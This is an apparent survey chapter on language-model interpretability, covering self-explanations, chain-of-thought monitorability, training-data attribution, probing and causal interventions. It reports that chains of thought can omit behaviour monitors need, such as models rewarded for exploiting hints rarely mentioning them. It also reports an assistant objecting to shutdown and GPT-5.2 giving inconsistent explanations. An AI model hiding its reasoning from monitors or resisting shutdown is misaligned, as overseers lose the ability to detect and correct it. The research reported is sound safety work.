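In 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve.

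Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers are better than sensible guesses from another model. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations gave higher gains for all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. A model's explanations therefore seem to draw on some information about itself that other models lack, but the other models' explanations provided about 90% of the benefit.

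Most of this evidence comes from yes-or-no questions, with language models as the predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tests human readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. The method is harder to apply to longer texts. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) notes that a reader may be able to predict from an explanation that a news summary will mention the main event, but not how the model will word it.

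### Training models to report on their computation

Instead of relying on the explanations a model happens to give, researchers can train it to give accurate ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers, then trained copies of a model to predict those answers. They trained for three kinds of report:

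- Whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the model's answer, and to what. Running the model without the hint gives the correct answer.
- How activation patching would change the output, for example whether inserting an activation from "Rome is the capital of" would change the model's completion of "Paris is the capital of" from France to Italy.
- Which inputs activate a given feature. The correct answers here were existing descriptions written by another language model.

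Li, Guo and colleagues kept the original model fixed while they trained the copy, so the copy is not strictly explaining itself. They compared the trained copy with a different model of similar size that had received the same training, and with the original model without that training.

| Report | Trained copy | Different trained model | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing a hint on Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
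| Effect of replacing an activation in Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| What activates a feature of Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |

The first two rows give the percentage of reports that were completely correct. The third gives the average score, out of 100, from a language model that compared each description with the existing one.

Training mattered most. Without it, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of test cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the answer changed in about half of them.

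The trained copy also did better than the different model on all three tasks, which Li, Guo and colleagues attribute to privileged access to its own internals. But close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features just as well, scoring about 77. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Much of the advantage in describing features therefore seems to come from similar activations, which make the inserted vectors easier to interpret.

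This can't explain the hint results, because the explainer received only text. A copy may do well on hints because it can work out what it would answer without the hint, and the original model would usually answer the same. In the activation experiments, Li, Guo and colleagues also trained a copy without showing it the inserted activation. It still predicted 59.9% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 64.0% with the activation, so most of the success with the activation must have come from the prompt and the location of the change.

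Li, Guo and colleagues also examined 100 feature descriptions that had scored zero. They judged that only about 27% were genuine errors by the trained model. Another 18% concerned features that activate too rarely to describe easily, which they also count as the model's errors. In 43.5% of cases, the existing description was wrong or ambiguous. For example, one feature activated on phrases such as "rather than", and the trained model correctly described it as marking contrasts, but the existing description mentioned technical terms. In another 11%, the judge had made a mistake.

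The scores may therefore underestimate the trained model. However, the researchers checked only outputs that scored zero, so they would have missed any wrong description that scored high because it matched an equally wrong reference.

### Using unfaithful reasoning for oversight

A chain of thought can be useful without being a complete account of the computation. Suppose the invented model writes "The user seems to think it's Sydney, so I'll agree." A developer who reads this has found a problem worth investigating, even if other causes also contributed to the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues report that Emmons and colleagues make this argument for monitoring models while they run. On this view, the important property is monitorability, meaning whether a person or another model can detect the behaviour of interest from the text.

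*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) states a minimum condition for this. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning and *O* the output. The reasoning must carry information about the output that the prompt doesn't already provide:

*I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*) = *H*(*O* | *X*) − *H*(*O* | *X*, *Z*) > 0

*H* measures uncertainty. If the model writes the same sentence whether it is about to answer "Sydney" or "Canberra", the sentence doesn't reduce uncertainty about the answer and can't help a monitor. Reducing uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient, because a real monitor may miss information that an ideal one would use.

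Li, Ma and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to judge whether another model had correctly analysed security flaws in computer code. The judges received the code, the other model's reasoning and final answer, and a reference answer. On analyses by DeepSeek-14B, their majority verdict was right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across analyses by three models, the judges identified only 4 of 34 incorrect ones. Two people who labelled the DeepSeek-14B analyses agreed moderately well, so the task was not impossible with the information available.

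A monitor's success can also mislead researchers about what the reasoning contributes. In a second experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of a hint from an authority, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well. Tests of monitoring should therefore include a monitor that isn't given the reasoning.

A more serious objection is that the text may omit the behaviour that an overseer wants to detect. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned those hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring can also fail on tasks too hard for a model to do without writing down its steps. However, its experiments cover only harmless behaviours and models with up to 31 billion parameters,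 and a model could get full marks on its score by listing every possible influence. On current evidence, a suspicious chain of thought is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of anything suspicious is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Developers have had trouble measuring these properties. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose indicators for five conditions that monitoring depends on. The conditions form a chain, so the earliest one to fail shows where monitoring first broke down. Developers could choose how to measure each indicator, which would let them adopt better methods over time. But figures from different developers would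 be hard to compare unless each developer also disclosed its methods, since different methods can disagree, as Young's two did.

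## Tracing behaviour to training data and stages of training

A model's responses to a prompt result from its training. Researchers trace this behaviour by asking which training documents led to an output, or when in training an ability appeared. Developers can use the answers to clean their data, and the answers also help researchers tell whether a model has memorised a phrase or learned a general pattern.

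### The ideal experiment

To measure one document's effect on an output, a researcher would train the model again without it. Let *f* be the logit difference between Sydney and Canberra, *θ* the parameters after training on every document, and *θ*₋ₘ the parameters after training on everything except document *m*. Then

effect of *m* = *f*(*θ*) − *f*(*θ*₋ₘ)

The invented Sydney model has a logit difference of 0.61. If retraining without a certain travel blog gives 0.58, the blog contributed 0.03 towards Sydney. (All numbers for this model are still made up.)

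Nobody can retrain a model once for every document. The English part of C4, a collection of web text, has 365 million examples (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*), so a full answer would take 365 million training runs. A single comparison is also unreliable, because two runs on identical data end with different parameters if the random starting values or the order of the documents differ. If the measured result typically varies by 0.05 between such runs, a change of 0.03 could be noise, and the researcher would have to average over many runs to find out.

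### Influence functions

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over *N* documents,

*J*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*),

where *L* measures how badly the model predicts document *z*ᵢ. Suppose document *z*ₘ gets a little extra weight *ε*, so that training minimises *J*(*θ*) + *ε L*(*z*ₘ, *θ*). An *ε* of 1/*N* is the same as adding a second copy of the document, and −1/*N* is the same as removing it. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

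∇*J*(*θ*) + *ε* ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, *θ*) = 0

Differentiating with respect to *ε*, at *ε* = 0, shows how the parameters move:

*H* · d*θ*/d*ε* + ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, *θ*) = 0, so d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, *θ*)

*H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of *J*. The chain rule then converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the output:

influence of *z*ₘ on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, *θ*)

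The term −∇*L* is the direction in which the parameters must move to predict the document better. *H*⁻¹ makes the move small in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because moving far would sharply raise the loss on the other documents, and large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat. ∇*f* measures how much the move changes the logit difference.

With a single parameter, if ∇*f* is 2, *H* is 4 and ∇*L* is −3, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. In a training set of 100 documents, removing the document should lower the logit difference by about 1.5/100, or 0.015. If *H* were 0.5, the effect would be eight times as large.

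This takes a lot of computation for real models because *H* has a row and a column for every parameter. With 8 billion parameters, *H* has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Older algorithms never write the matrix out, but they may need thousands of steps, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient. A researcher can do the part involving *H* once per output and reuse the result, but still needs a gradient for every document under consideration.

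Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation needed for both the curvature and the gradients. Their approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent of each other. Within a layer, it also treats the incoming activations as independent of the gradients at the layer's output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces one matrix of a trillion numbers with two of a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the approximation by refitting the scale of the curvature along each direction. To compute fewer gradients, they processed dozens of outputs together and used shared words to preselect some of the candidate documents. This allowed them to study models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they covered only the feed-forward layers and a fraction of the training data.

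They found that influence was spread over many documents, which suggests that typical outputs don't come from memorising a handful of texts. The connection between influential documents and the output also became more abstract in larger models. When an assistant objected to being shut down, the most influential documents for the 810-million-parameter model shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential document was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

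A document had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. By that pattern, "Australia's capital, Sydney" could push our model towards its mistake, but "Sydney, Australia's capital" would have almost no effect.

### What the estimate leaves out

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Developers stop training large networks before that, and many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, so *H* may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a related matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal. This makes the matrix invertible, but the formula then estimates how the finished model would respond to extra weight on a document, with a penalty for moving far from its current parameters and outputs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar,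 interprets its scores this way rather than as predictions about retraining.

The difference matters for anything that develops in stages during training. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss the formation of complex circuits, because a document that was essential early on may have little effect on the finished model. They also computed influence on pretrained models, although the assistant that objected to the shutdown had been fine-tuned, or trained further on narrower data. The novel may therefore help explain why a pretrained model assigns such a reply a high probability, but not what fine-tuning added.

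In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors, incomplete convergence, and the definition of influence functions, since a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

### Comparing gradients during training

TracIn avoids the Hessian by using checkpoints, copies of the model that developers save during training. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes its score as a sum over checkpoints *θ*₁ to *θ*ₖ:

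score = Σ *η*ₜ ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, *θ*ₜ) · ∇*L*(*q*, *θ*ₜ)

Here *q* is the output to explain, with its prompt, and *η*ₜ is the learning rate, which scales each training step. A step on document *z*ₘ moves the parameters by −*η*ₜ∇*L*(*z*ₘ). To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on *q* by *η*ₜ times the dot product of the loss gradients for *q* and *z*ₘ. A high score means that training on the document also made the output more likely at the time.

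Unlike an influence function, TracIn can detect a document that mattered only early in training. But it adds up the document's immediate effects without accounting for whether later training reversed them. Texts with large gradients can also dominate the ranking, so a variant called LESS compares only the directions of the gradients.

### Searching the training text

The cheapest approach ignores the model's parameters and looks for training documents that resemble the output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built such a search for the open OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI. For the largest of these, it covers all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. The system works in five steps:

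1. Find the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches whose words are rarest in combination, which favours long and unusual ones.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight.

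An index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, makes this fast. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

A match shows that the model could have seen the phrase, but not that the phrase caused the output. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating matches as causes of an output or as evidence for what it says. Suppose our model writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and the search returns a page that begins "Many tourists believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia". If the page goes on to correct the mistake, training on it may have made the model more likely to answer Canberra.

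The search can also miss a real source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, each of which interrupts the match. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked.

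### Testing the scores

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, propose testing attribution scores by whether they predict the outputs of retrained models. Computing their linear datamodeling score requires training a new model on each of many random subsets of the training data. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of its documents' attribution scores. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, where 1 means that both rank the subsets in the same order.

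Suppose our model's training set has four parts, and a method gives them scores of +0.30 (A), +0.10 (B), −0.05 (C) and −0.20 (D) for the preference for Sydney. The researcher trains a new model on each pair of parts.

| Training data | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual logit difference | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
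| A and D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3 | 4 |
| B and C | 0.05 | 0.55 | 4 | 3 |
| B and D | −0.10 | 0.30 | 5 | 5 |
| C and D | −0.25 | 0.20 | 6 | 6 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or about 0.89. The correlation depends only on the order of the values, so it can be high even when every predicted value is too low.

Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 retrained models, which restricts the test to small models or short training runs. For example, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter language model on 100 random halves of a dataset. Its new method scored only 0.11, even after a wide search of settings, and did worse than EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity.

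The sum of scores also assumes that documents don't interact. Suppose two travel sites both contain "Australia's capital, Sydney". Removing one site and retraining lowers the logit difference from 0.61 to 0.60, whichever site is removed, but removing both lowers it to 0.31. The separate effects add up to only 0.02, while the joint effect is 0.30. The sum can also be too large. If the model needs both documents to learn something, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so adding the two scores counts it twice. To show that a group of documents matters, a researcher should therefore remove the whole group.

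For models too large to retrain, Chang and colleagues take the finished model, perform one more training step on a single retrieved document, and measure how much the probability of the output rises. They average this rise over the top ten documents. If a step on the travel blog raised the probability of Sydney from 0.550 to 0.556, the blog would score 0.006. This test takes little compute, but it measures the document's effect on the finished model, not its effect during the original training. It also favours gradient methods over text search, because it resembles what gradient methods calculate.

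### Does text search do as well?

Researchers disagree about whether gradient methods are worth the computation they require, partly because they test different things. Chang and colleagues traced 5,415 facts in a model with 8 billion parameters. Their gradient method, TrackStar, was best at finding documents that raised the probability of the answer when the model was trained further on them, but BM25 was better at finding documents that stated the fact. The two kinds of document overlapped more in larger models.

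They also showed how much a test can overstate a method's performance. TRAK, Park and colleagues' gradient method, scored about 0.40 out of 1 when it had to pick out the right sentences from 300 distractors per fact, but only 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences.

Word overlap gives BM25 an advantage in such tests, because a document that states a fact usually contains the same names as the question. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by replacing names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft. The table gives the share of supporting documents that each method placed in its top 50. Representation similarity compares the model's internal vectors for two texts and needs no gradients.

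| Model | BM25 | Representation similarity | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.493 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.236 | 0.552 | 0.584 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 |

Gradients clearly beat word matching here, but on the largest model they were no better than comparing representations.

Jiao and colleagues also used the methods to choose training data, and simple alternatives did as well or better. After 30,000 training steps, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3% on seven benchmarks with data chosen by either BM25 or gradient similarity, although gradient similarity took 11 times as much computing power. The model averaged 50.6% with data chosen by a small classifier that rates how educational a text is, and 49.8% with randomly chosen data. These differences are small, so the extra computation for gradient similarity is hard to justify.

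Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why gradient methods fail. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so the model could have learned them only from known documents. With one document per fact, TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered less than 10%, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

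Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and the other tokens' scores outweigh theirs. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability *p*, the gradient of −log *p* contains the factor 1 − *p*, so a token predicted with probability 0.98 keeps only 2% of its possible weight. Such tokens often state what the model has learned. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. In one setting, this raised the recall of a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%.

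The new loss also helped on real facts. When Yu and colleagues removed the documents TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by 40% with the new loss and 8% without it. They averaged over eight random seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Counting only the top tokens had a much smaller effect here, which suggests that their perfect score was partly due to the artificial data.

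Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether influential documents contain what the model had to learn. They removed from the training data every sentence they could find with a given grammatical construction or fact, and trained small GPT-2-type models on both the full and the reduced data. They kept only the test items that the model trained on the full data got right and the other got wrong, then looked at the ten training sentences with the most influence on each item.

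The target construction appeared in up to 86% of the top sentences for quantifiers after "there is" or "there are", but in at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". BM25 found reflexives perfectly, because it only had to match the word. Many apparent misses were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might well help a model learn "The boy hurt himself".

For facts, at most 35% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both things that the fact connects, such as Paris and France. BM25 did even worse, though its score improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct answer alone instead of contrasting it with a wrong one.

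The retraining results are a reason not to assume that a text supporting an answer caused the model to give it. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences they could identify that mention both parts of a fact, and for rarer names also those that mention only one. In the model trained on Wikipedia, this reduced accuracy by 3.2 points, from 20.5%. The model could evidently reach many answers in other ways, such as guessing a common city for the country. Some supporting sentences may also have escaped the filter. The study used one random seed and searched a sample of the data, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

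These benchmarks support using BM25 to find a text that states the answer, since it takes little compute and is hard to outperform when names match. Gradient methods are more useful when the source may share few words with the output. With either approach, researchers still have to change the training data before they can claim that a text caused the output.

Most outsiders can't take that last step with a commercial model because companies often withhold the training data, which searches like OLMoTrace also need. They can search public web text for "Australia's capital, Sydney", but a match shows only that the company might have trained the model on that text.

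### Finding when an ability appeared

Researchers also use checkpoints to find when in training a model acquires an ability. At each checkpoint, they measure both the model's behaviour and some internal property of the network. If the two measurements change together, the researchers alter the training to test whether one depends on the other.

For the Sydney model, the behavioural measure could be the average logit difference between the largest city and the capital across 100 places. The internal measure could be how much of that difference disappears when the researcher ablates the attention head that contributed 0.51 on the Australian prompt. If both measures rise sharply between 20 and 30 billion training tokens, this is only a correlation, since many other things change in the same period. The evidence that the preference depends on the head to develop would be much stronger if the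 researcher trained a new model with the head suppressed and the preference never appeared.

The choice of measure can make a gradual change look sudden. If the logit difference climbs steadily from −0.3 to 0.3, the model's preferred answer still flips from Canberra to Sydney at a single point. A continuous measure avoids this problem, and closely spaced checkpoints help show whether a change was abrupt.

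The best-known study of this kind is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. To track behaviour, they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which reflects how well it uses the earlier text. To track the model's internals, they measured how strongly heads attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. In models with at least two layers, both measures jumped in the same short period early in training. One-layer models, which can't normally form induction heads, showed no such jump.

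Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a single layer could form these heads, and the jump appeared in one-layer models too. Disabling the heads after training also made small models much worse at using earlier text, but the evidence for larger models was only correlational.

Later work intervened on training more directly. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen et al., 2023) studied BERT, in which some attention heads learn to follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. These heads appeared abruptly during training, and grammatical ability improved soon afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this attention pattern throughout training, the model didn't develop the same grammatical ability. Suppressing it for only a short period improved the model overall, so a structure can be necessary for one ability and still compete with others.

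A researcher who follows a single head may lose track of the mechanism. Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked several abilities in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads responsible for an ability sometimes changed during training, but the overall procedure stayed the same. If our head's contribution fell from 0.51 to zero at a later checkpoint, another head might have taken over its role.

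Researchers can also change the training data and measure the effect. Sindlinger and colleagues trained separate models on increasing amounts of text, with and without sentences that contain words like "anymore" in a negative context. Accuracy on these words rose from 34% with 68 million tokens to 86% with 5.6 billion. Removing the sentences lowered accuracy by 16 points with the smaller amount of text and by 32 with the larger, where it fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. This ability seems to depend heavily on direct examples, though the test had only 100 sentence pairs. Other constructions depend on them less. In a study that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, models learned phrases like "a beautiful five days" from related constructions after researchers had removed the phrases themselves.

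### Before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is a checkpoint analysis with two checkpoints. Because the tuned model starts from the original's weights, a given attention head often has a similar role in both models, and researchers can patch activations from one into the other.

Suppose developers fine-tune the Sydney model on geography questions, and it now gives Canberra a probability of 0.85 and Sydney 0.10, a logit difference of about −2.14. Inserting one head's output from the tuned model into the original changes the original's logit difference from 0.61 to −1.18. This closes about 65% of the gap, so much of the improvement passes through this head. However, the head itself may not have changed, since earlier layers could be providing better input. The researcher can check this by copying the head's weights instead of its output.

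*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) used cross-model patching to compare Llama-7B with versions fine-tuned on other material, including arithmetic. The models had to remember which object was in which box, and the original and tuned versions mainly used the same circuit. The tuned models did better because they handled information about the position of the right object more accurately, not because they had learned a new procedure. The study covers one task and one family of models, so fine-tuning could still build new mechanisms for other tasks or in other models.

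## Finding what information a representation holds

To conclude that fine-tuning improved a model's handling of positional information, researchers need a way to tell what information a vector holds. A statement such as "the vector at 'is' encodes the country" could mean any of the following:

- An analyst can read the country from the vector. To test this, the analyst trains a probe to predict it.
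- The model uses the country in later layers. The analyst can remove the information and check whether the output changes.
- The vector stores the country in a particular form, such as four directions after layer 15. Exchanging only those directions between two prompts should then change the output as if only the country had changed.

Evidence for one of these claims isn't enough to support the others. For example, a probe might recover the number of letters in "Australia" even if no later layer uses that number.

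### Training a probe

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the invented Sydney model's vector at the last word of a prompt holds the continent of the country in question. The analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Write 2,000 prompts about 100 countries, in varied wording, and label each with one of five continents.
2. Run the model and save the vector *h* at the last word after a chosen layer, say layer 15.
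3. Train a classifier on 1,600 of the vectors, leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest choice is a linear probe, *p*(continent) = softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where training sets the matrix *A* and the vector *b*.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other 400 vectors.
5. Train the same classifier on a control, such as random labels, and compare.

If the probe is 92% accurate, it does far better than guessing. But the vector probably also identifies the country, so the probe may have learned a list of countries and their continents, such as Australia in Oceania and Kenya in Africa, in which case the knowledge of continents would be in the probe rather than the model.

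Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control for this. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. Here each country would get a random continent, so all 20 prompts about Australia might have the label "Africa". A probe can only succeed by recognising the country and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. If the probe scores 70% on the random labels,

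selectivity = 92 − 70 = 22 percentage points.

The 70% shows that the probe could have memorised much of the real list, but as Barez and colleagues note, low selectivity leaves open what the probe relied on. Testing on countries absent from training would give clearer evidence. A memorised list is useless for those countries, so 92% accuracy on them would suggest that the model's vectors group countries by continent.

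Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an older recurrent language model. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 categories.

| Source of the vectors | Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
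| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large network was barely more accurate than the linear probe but much better at memorising. Reducing the number of hidden units helped with this problem, but dropout, a popular way to keep probes from overfitting, didn't reliably solve it.

Probes on the untrained layers scored 96.3%, so the 96.6% for layer 2 is little evidence that ELMo learned anything about parts of speech there. Layer 2's higher selectivity is better evidence. Probes on layer 1 were more accurate than those on layer 2, but Hewitt and Liang suggest this may be because they can identify the words more easily.

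### How powerful a probe should be

A linear probe can find only information that is easy to extract, which helps if the aim is to learn what the model has made accessible. The model may also store useful properties in ways that a linear probe misses. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words. But the network scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, so its advantage could reflect its greater capacity to learn. With settings chosen for selectivity, a network with two hidden layers still beat the bilinear probe by 1.8 points. Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo encodes some information about sentence structure non-linearly.

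Information theory raises a more basic problem. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, cite an argument by Pimentel and colleagues based on the data-processing inequality. If *x* is the text, *h*(*x*) the vector computed from it and *Z* the property,

*I*(*Z*; *h*(*x*)) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *x*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The network can't add information about *Z* that the text didn't contain. "The capital of Australia is" already determines the continent for anyone who knows geography, so an unlimited probe would learn at least as much from the text as from the vector. What the network can change is how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring that instead. Voita and Titov's version counts the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels it predicts, which penalises a probe that has to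 store a long list.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. It tested a method that prompts the model for the property instead of training a separate classifier on its vectors. The method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite. If success on random labels came entirely from the probe, the probe should do equally well on any vectors. But in Hewitt and Liang's own results, the same linear probe scored between 65.2% and 75.7% on random labels depending on where the vectors came from. The control score partly measures how easily a probe can identify a word from its vector.

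Assigning random labels to words also doesn't test for other shortcuts, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which vectors from a chain of thought would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied still outperformed this control, with an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, and 1 to perfect separation.

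A linear probe is a sensible default because it needs less correction for memorisation. If only a powerful probe succeeds, the analyst needs stronger controls before concluding that the model represents the information.

### Removing a property

Even a perfectly controlled probe can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the property from the vector and letting the model continue. Elazar and colleagues use a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

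1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions the probe relies on. For a single direction *w*, the new vector is *h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing anything from a vector may harm the model, so as a control, the analyst separately removes the same number of random directions. In the continent example, suppose the model names 85% of capitals correctly at first, 83% after the analyst removes random directions, and 60% after removing the continent. The model then seems to use the continent, or something closely correlated with it, to name capitals.

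Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The original accuracy was about 94%, which is high because BERT's input included the word it had to predict.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
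| Part of speech, 45 categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing would give, but removing them did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (about 0.09), though six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated.

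The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is strong, because removing it did much more damage than removing random directions. In a version of the test where BERT couldn't see the word, accuracy fell by 74 points on conjunctions but only 9 on nouns. BERT started to replace words like "and" and "of" with words like "rotate" and "say". The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker. Removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

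Elazar and colleagues used a second control to check whether the procedure had also removed other properties. They gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only 74% for grammatical relations, so in the case of relations the procedure must have destroyed other information too.

Even if removing a property has no effect at one layer, the model may use it at another. When the word was masked, removing information about phrase boundaries harmed BERT most in the middle layers. Removing part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. So a model may not rely on a property most in the layer where it is easiest to read. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered the property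 from what was left.

### Swapping a property between two inputs

Removing a property from a vector shows that the property matters, but not that the vector has a separate part for it. To test for a separate part, researchers use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which a hypothesis predicts the exact output. They write the hypothesis as a small causal model. For the capital prompts, the causal model could have two variables, the country and the requested attribute, and output the value of that attribute for that country.

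Suppose the base prompt is "The capital of France is" and the replacement comes from "The currency of Japan is". Patching the entire vector at the last word would probably transfer both variables, the country and the requested attribute, so the hypothetical model would answer "yen". If the analyst has found the part that holds only the country, replacing that part should give "Tokyo", which fits neither prompt.

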